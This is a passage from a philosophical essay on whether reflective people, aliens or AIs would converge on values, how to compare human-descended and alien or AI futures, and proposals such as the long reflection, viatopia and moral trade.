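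One reply is that all pleasant experiences attract the person who has them, so the best experience is the most attractive one. But people value some experiences that don't attract them in this simple sense, such as exhausting exercise or a sad film. An addict may also be strongly drawn to an experience he thinks is worthless.

Suppose, for illustration, that ten such questions remain open and that two utilitarians have an independent 90% chance of agreeing on each. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With fifty questions, it is about 0.5%. People who aren't both utilitarians have many more questions to agree on, such as whether beauty or knowledge is valuable for its own sake and how to weigh them against happiness.

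Free parameters are a strong objection to convergence on the *best* future, but a much weaker one to agreement that a particular future is good. MacAskill and Moorhouse are interested in futures that achieve most of the possible value, and they assume that only a narrow range of futures would do so. One wrong answer could then lose nearly all of that value. The viewer's question, whether a particular future is good, is much easier. Two utilitarians who disagree about exactly what bliss consists of will both prefer a world of delighted mathematicians to one of indifferent copyists.

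The same distinction affects how to read MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the future's value. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. He raised this to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, then lowered it slightly to between 5% and 10%. The estimate is an informed judgement rather than a calculation, and it is based more on the hope that people with different values could trade than on any hope that they would agree.

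A future worth 5% of the maximum might still be enormously better than the present. A galaxy full of friendship and discovery could be worth that little if a stranger arrangement of the same matter would have been worth twenty times as much. So the estimate is compatible with both the insider's love of her world and the solitary thinker's complaint that it is poor compared to what it could have been.

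### One mountain or several

Lukas Gloor also compares moral views to mountains, but he thinks there are probably several mountains rather than the single one Parfit pictured. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, he imagines a person looking into fog. When it lifts, she may see one unmistakable mountain, in which case moral realism is true. Or she may see several, each of which represents a complete and coherent moral view that a thoughtful person could adopt.

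On this picture, people who reflect well would agree about a great deal. They could all understand the same range of possible views, and they might all judge it better to spend money on reducing poverty than on a luxury watch. But "doing good" is too vague to settle contested questions in fields such as population ethics. Two people could understand all the arguments about the repugnant conclusion and still adopt different views, without either having made a mistake.

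One person might also arrive at different values on different occasions. Gloor imagines a comfortable retreat where someone can reflect for as long as she likes with an AI adviser and simulated copies of her younger self. One copy might read Parfit before discovering LessWrong, and another might do the reverse. If all the copies ended up with the same values, she could reasonably say that she had discovered what she valued. If they ended up with different ones, Gloor would call her values *under-defined*, because nothing about her would determine which set was hers. Hänni's twelve solitary thinkers, who look down on one another, would be a clear example of under-defined values.

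Even this experiment would not prove that there are several mountains, because, as Gloor admits, what look like separate hills may be the outskirts of one huge mountain that nobody has recognised. The retreat's design might also cause the copies to disagree. A person who spends years there may grow lonely and lose the sense of urgency that comes from living among people who need help. If every copy felt this way, they might all agree on values that none would have held outside.

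If Gloor is right, we should expect reflective people to agree partly, and agreement looks much firmer on some questions than on others. People with very different theories already agree that torment is bad for the one who suffers it. But nothing in Gloor's view suggests that reflection alone would lead everyone to agree on how much the timing of moons is worth.

According to MacAskill and Moorhouse, the common view that reflection would lead humans to agree with one another but not with aliens or AIs is less plausible than it first appears. They think the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead them all to the same specific view. If something more powerful did, such as much stronger arguments for one view, it would probably work on aliens and AIs as well.

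This is convincing for agreement about the best possible future, but less so for agreement about whether a future is good at all. Humans feel pain and depend on others as children. These shared experiences might well lead most of them to value friendship, even if they never agreed on how much of it an ideal world would contain. An AI that nobody ever looked after might not value friendship at all.

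However, the galaxy-beings may have lost these human traits long ago. If a being has never had a body or a childhood, its descent from humans is a weak reason to expect it and the viewer to agree. Hänni can accept this, because his preference for a world that humans grew into doesn't depend on the viewer coming to appreciate it.

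## Choosing between futures before one can assess them

People today can make some futures more likely than others. They can't visit a future before choosing it, but they can consider how it would come about. In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Hänni tells them to expect "a great deal of incomprehensible coolness" in a human future, if things go right, and "incomprehensible valueless nonsense" in an alien one. They can't name the worthwhile projects a human future would contain. They are relying on the people who will take up those projects, as a father who knows no chemistry may expect his daughter's research to be worthwhile because he knows how carefully she chooses what to work on.

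### Human-grown and alien futures

Hänni has two reasons for this preference: human ways of developing tend to get things right, and people care to some extent about guiding their own development for its own sake. The first reason is a prediction about what the future will contain, so it could be false. The second applies to any future that humans guide, whatever it contains.

Suppose, for illustration, that a human-grown world has a 30% chance of being good and an alien one has a 10% chance, and that good worlds are worth 100 and all others nothing. The expected values are then 30 and 10. If good alien worlds were worth 400 instead, the alien world's expected value would be 40, and the viewer should prefer it. Adding 5 for a history of human guidance would raise the human-grown world only to 35. Unless people care about such guidance far more than this, the choice depends mainly on whether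 the first ground is true.

A future can descend from humans without being guided by human judgement. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that evolutionary forces might determine the long-term future even if nearly everyone shared the same moral view. Galaxy-beings who had won a hundred thousand years of races for territory would have human ancestors, but the first ground would give no reason to expect their world to be good.

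Hänni wants humans to go on becoming more capable for a very long time, perhaps forever. He thinks they should not build AIs more generally capable than individual humans, except for smarter versions of individual humans. He also thinks a universe tiled with happy present-day humans would be much worse than one with a wild variety of galaxy-humans.

### What the aliens could say

An alien could also make Hänni's argument, saying that its own way of developing tends to get things right and that it therefore expects hidden worth in its own future and nonsense in the human one. Similarly, two people raised in rival religions may each trust their upbringing, but this gives a third person no reason to join either religion.

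A subjectivist can accept this symmetry. Two mothers in a shipwreck may each reach for her own child without thinking the other is making a mistake. But on this view the alien future is worthless only from a human standpoint, and Hänni says people would come to consider their projects profound, and would be correct.

A realist needs evidence that human development is more reliable, and it can't just be that humans end up with human values. She might point out that people publish objections, listen to complaints and sometimes change their minds. But if aliens did these things too, her argument would be a reason to prefer thoughtful futures to thoughtless ones, and to prefer human futures only to the extent that humans were more likely to be thoughtful.

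The objection also assumes that the aliens ask what is worthwhile. A machine that covers planets with paperclips might have no opinion about whether paperclips are good, just as a thermostat has no opinion about warmth, and then nobody in that future would make the rival claim. If the aliens do make it, and can defend it against criticism, their world has something in common with the mathematicians' world. The symmetry objection is therefore a good reason not to dismiss every alien future, but it gives little support to futures that resemble the copyists' world.

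The AIs in Hänni's case have also promptly replaced everything remotely human. This is some evidence of how they treat others, but weaker evidence of what they will be like a million years later. Many peoples live on land their ancestors took by force, and some of them have since written wonderful music.

### Welcoming strange descendants

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would be delighted by a future full of artificial and alien minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand, but he does not expect a good future by default. He thinks wanting all kinds of minds to flourish is itself a human value, which a machine won't acquire automatically. He imagines ant-people who would kill humans if they could and refrain only because humans are well defended. Humans could still wish them well, but that wouldn't make them return the goodwill.

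Soares tentatively guesses that an evolved alien species would usually do more good with the universe than an AI built by anything like current methods, because evolution might have given the aliens some concerns that humans share. He therefore doesn't divide futures into human and non-human ones. He accepts that he is judging by his own values, but these include concern for beings who don't share them.

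The economist Robin Hanson criticises such worries as partiality towards one's own kind. Values have changed throughout history, and a farmer from 1500 would find much to hate in a modern city. Hanson regards the AIs people make as descendants too, and thinks much of the fear of them is a fear of the future in general. This is a fair criticism of someone who would object to any mind made of silicon, but it doesn't answer Soares's worry that the machines might care about nothing worth having, or that there might be nobody there to enjoy anything.

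Hänni compares human history to the history of a species. A modern species usually shares more with its own ancestors than with another species whose line split off long before those ancestors lived. He suggests from this that a galaxy-human world would seem more meaningful to people today than an alien one. Hanson could use the same comparison, since an AI trained on human writing might be more like a species that branched off recently than a distant one.

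The disagreement then depends on what such AIs would be like. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* argues that low expectations often come from the stereotype of a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and cites a Twitter poll in support. A poll can show how people picture AI, but not whether that picture is accurate.

In his essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", Paul Christiano asks which AIs would be *good successors*, meaning AIs that people could be glad to hand the world over to even though those AIs weren't trying to do what people wanted. *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI* notes that Christiano finds only a subtle connection between this question and whether an AI deserves moral consideration. For instance, people owe kindness to a dog but wouldn't put it in charge of a country.

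In Christiano's thought experiment, people simulate the Earth until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than their own. They watch how its members behave, and hand over control only if it seems like a civilisation that would do the same for others. Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling. If many civilisations risk destroying themselves, each might do better when those willing to trust others can recognise one another. The aliens could reason in the same way, and this gives the two civilisations a basis for cooperation.

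The observers in this experiment know far more than the viewer of a video, because they can search the civilisation's archives and see what happens when its circumstances change. They don't need to talk to anyone or learn any practices. But the simulation would rerun hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and if simulated animals can feel pain, that is a strong reason never to run the experiment. Christiano still concludes that people should prefer AI that tries to do what they want, because they could then decide later whether to hand anything over.

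### Acting from attachment

Some philosophers think people should start from what they already care about. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Samuel Scheffler denies that concern for later people has to wait for a satisfactory theory of population ethics. He argues that people already have reasons for this concern, because they love humanity, value practices that will end unless others continue them, have an interest in their successors' survival, and stand in a kind of reciprocal relation to them. A choir singer can want choirs to exist in 200 years without first deciding between the total and average views.

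Scheffler distinguishes *valuing* a thing from believing it is valuable. Someone who values her choir would be distressed if it closed, and sees reasons to help it that don't apply to equally good choirs elsewhere. Scheffler thinks this attachment requires acquaintance, so nobody can value children not yet conceived, or symphonies not yet written, as they value existing ones. He traces concern for the future to people's desire to sustain what they value now, including humanity's habit of inventing new things.

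Scheffler draws on G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of existing value. Suppose a museum can either add a painting worth 5 to its collection without destroying anything, or add one worth 10 by destroying an existing one worth 5. Someone who cares only about total value will be indifferent, since both options raise the total by 5. Cohen thought that we have a reason to preserve particular valuable things that goes beyond the amount of value in them, and that every sane person feels this to some degree.

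Cohen's bias is a strong reason to prevent AIs from replacing everything human, even if what they built would be somewhat better. People can act on this reason without knowing anything about the world the AIs would build. But Hänni asks people to set near-term effects aside, and after a million years hardly any existing painting or choir is likely to survive in either future. A human-grown future might contain something descended from the choir, after each generation had kept what it loved and altered the rest. Attachment gives people a reason to begin that process, but they can't use it to judge whether the result would be better than the alien world.

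Hilary Greaves, reviewing *Why Worry About Future Generations?* from an impartialist's perspective, thinks much of what Scheffler offers describes how people already care about the future, whereas the impartialist explains why they *should* care. If people love humanity because human lives are valuable, the value of those lives is the more basic reason. Scheffler's defenders can answer that an attachment can be a reason in its own right. A daughter has a special reason to visit her father in hospital that doesn't depend on his being more valuable than the man in the next bed. This is convincing for fathers and choirs, but an alien AI with attachments of its own would have equally good reasons to sustain an alien world.

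Scheffler claimed in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013) that the existence of future people matters more to us than our own survival. He observed that everyone alive today will die fairly soon, and that nobody treats this as a catastrophe. But in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, humans can no longer reproduce, and people despair. In *Valuing the “Afterlife”* (2023), Hiller finds a fallacy in this argument. Suppose a woman crosses a desert with a dozen apples and a dozen oranges, but no water. Having both fruits is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having neither is worth 0 because she will die. Losing the apples lowers the value by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100. It doesn't follow that the oranges matter more, because she might have lost them first. In James's story, people face both their own deaths and the end of humanity, so their despair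 doesn't show which loss is worse.

Riedener argues in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation* that attachment gives people less reason to act for the distant future. He imagines "schmusic", in which performers move magnets around an audience that can sense magnetic fields. People today can't appreciate schmusic, and they don't even know whether future people will enjoy anything like it. They can only try to promote future welfare, whatever it turns out to be. Riedener compares this to praising a soup without being able to taste it, and calls it inauthentic. He concludes that, other things being equal, people should care more about living strangers, whose friendships and achievements they can understand.

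Riedener's argument assumes that a good life contains several objective goods. He allows that if pleasure were the only good, people could authentically care about pleasure in the distant future. Even without hedonism, the argument seems to prove too much. A grandmother who pays for her granddaughter's physics degree may find physics incomprehensible, but her gift is still authentic. Riedener could reply that she at least knows and loves the girl. Still, a poor understanding of a good is not evidence that the good is small. His argument also gives little help in choosing between two distant futures, because people understand the goods in both poorly.

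### The long reflection

If people can't tell which future is better, they could delay the choice until they know more. Toby Ord and William MacAskill propose a *long reflection*, in which humanity would make itself safe from extinction and then spend thousands of years working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years. If humanity then survived for a billion years, the debate would take up 0.001% of that time.

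*Reflecting on the Long Reflection* objects that people would have to settle many of the questions before they could start discussing them. Ending the danger of nuclear war, for example, might require a world government, and whether to have one is a question for the reflection. MacAskill suggests that people might first increase their own intelligence, but they would want to reflect on whether to do that too. A defender can reply that people could postpone only the decisions they can't undo. This helps with some changes to laws and borders, which people could reverse, but people who had changed their own nature might no longer want to change it back.

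The reflection could also be unstable. About 500 generations would have to give up benefits for people they would never meet. A group that expected to gain most by settling the galaxy first would have a reason to leave early, and the more likely others were to leave, the less reason it would have to wait. If the chance of somebody breaking the agreement were 2% in each century, the chance of it lasting 10,000 years would be 0.98^100, or about 13%. People might prevent this by creating a government powerful enough to stop anyone from leaving, but that government could itself be a catastrophe.

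Computers might shorten the wait. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* cites an estimate that all the humans who ever lived have performed about 10^36 mental computations, and that a planet-sized computer could perform 10^42 every second. If moral philosophy consisted mainly of computation, the reflection might take days. But people would still have to survive until they had built the computer, and philosophers may learn from living through events as well as from calculating. The essay's example is Thucydides, who hoped to write a history for all time but could not have written it without living through the Peloponnesian War.

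If Raz is right that some values exist only once people have a practice that sustains them, 10 billion people who only debated would be like people in 1500 trying to assess opera. They would do better to let small communities try out unfamiliar ways of life, and then talk with the people who had lived them. They can't talk with the galaxy-beings, who don't exist yet. A long reflection therefore wouldn't require engaging with the distant future's inhabitants, but it would keep that engagement possible for later people.

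### Aiming for a good place to choose from

MacAskill's more general proposal, in an essay for Forethought, is *viatopia*, a stage that society passes through on its way to a future close to the best possible one, whatever that turns out to be. He thinks people need an aim like this because the arrival of superintelligent AI could be too fast and too large to handle without one. They don't need to know the final destination, just as a teenager who has no idea what she wants to do can still see that a good education will help. The long reflection is one possible form of viatopia, and there may be others that don't involve a pause.

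This is sensible advice for people who can't assess the possible futures, and it requires no contact with future beings. They can try to avoid extinction, keep power from falling into a few hands and protect free discussion without knowing anything about the timing of moons. But choosing which options to protect already involves a view about value. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), Amish parents objected to a law that required their children to attend school until age sixteen. The state could argue that school kept the children's options open, but the parents feared it would draw the children away from the Amish way of life. The Supreme Court sided with the parents, but no decision could have kept every option equally open.

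Someone designing a viatopia would have to make similar choices. In a society that allowed every experiment, somebody might create minds that suffer, but a society that banned risky experiments might never discover some of the best ways to live. The designer can reduce the problem by giving priority to preventing harms that people with very different theories recognise, such as torment, but she still has to decide how much freedom to give up for safety.

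### Trading with people who disagree

People who never agree about what is valuable may still be able to make a deal. A *moral trade* is an exchange that at least one side makes to improve the world. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think this makes the world better.

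The gains from trade could be far larger in the distant future. Suppose most people want a recognisable utopia with familiar pleasures and freedoms, while a smaller group wants as much total welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority all the other reachable galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. They wouldn't have to understand or admire each other's worlds, just as a coin collector can buy from someone who finds coins boring. Hänni's solitary thinker and the inhabitants she looks down on could make a similar deal if they met.

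Groups with different values can sometimes agree to use the same resources for both their goals. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create beings who are both blissful and wise. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think such deals are less likely between groups whose ideals are very specific and who always want more resources. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

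Threats could destroy much of this value. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her what she wants. Bob will probably think the world is worse for her threat, whether he gives in or not. Even rare threats matter if some bad things count for much more than good things that take the same resources to produce. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out threats, and each unit used this way does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The other 99% then produces at most 99 units of good, while the threats produce 100 units of harm, so the universe is slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people should try hard to prevent such threats, even if doing so has some downsides, but they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them.

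The rules of bargaining also affect who gets what. Suppose two groups are dividing 100 galaxies, each wants as many as possible, and they split equally whatever they gain by reaching an agreement. If both would get nothing without a deal, each receives 50. If one could seize 60 galaxies without a deal and the other only 20, they split the remaining 20 and end up with 70 and 30. Under majority rule, a group with 51% of the votes could take all 100. Each method favours different people, so whoever chooses the method is already partly deciding which values will shape the future.

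Moral trade also requires partners who can communicate and have something to offer. Future beings can trade with one another once they exist, but today the galaxy-beings can't offer anything or refuse a deal. People who care about them can bargain on their behalf but, like any representative of the distant future, risk misrepresenting them. Today's bargainers could leave some galaxies unclaimed so that later beings could negotiate for themselves, but they would still have to decide how many to leave.
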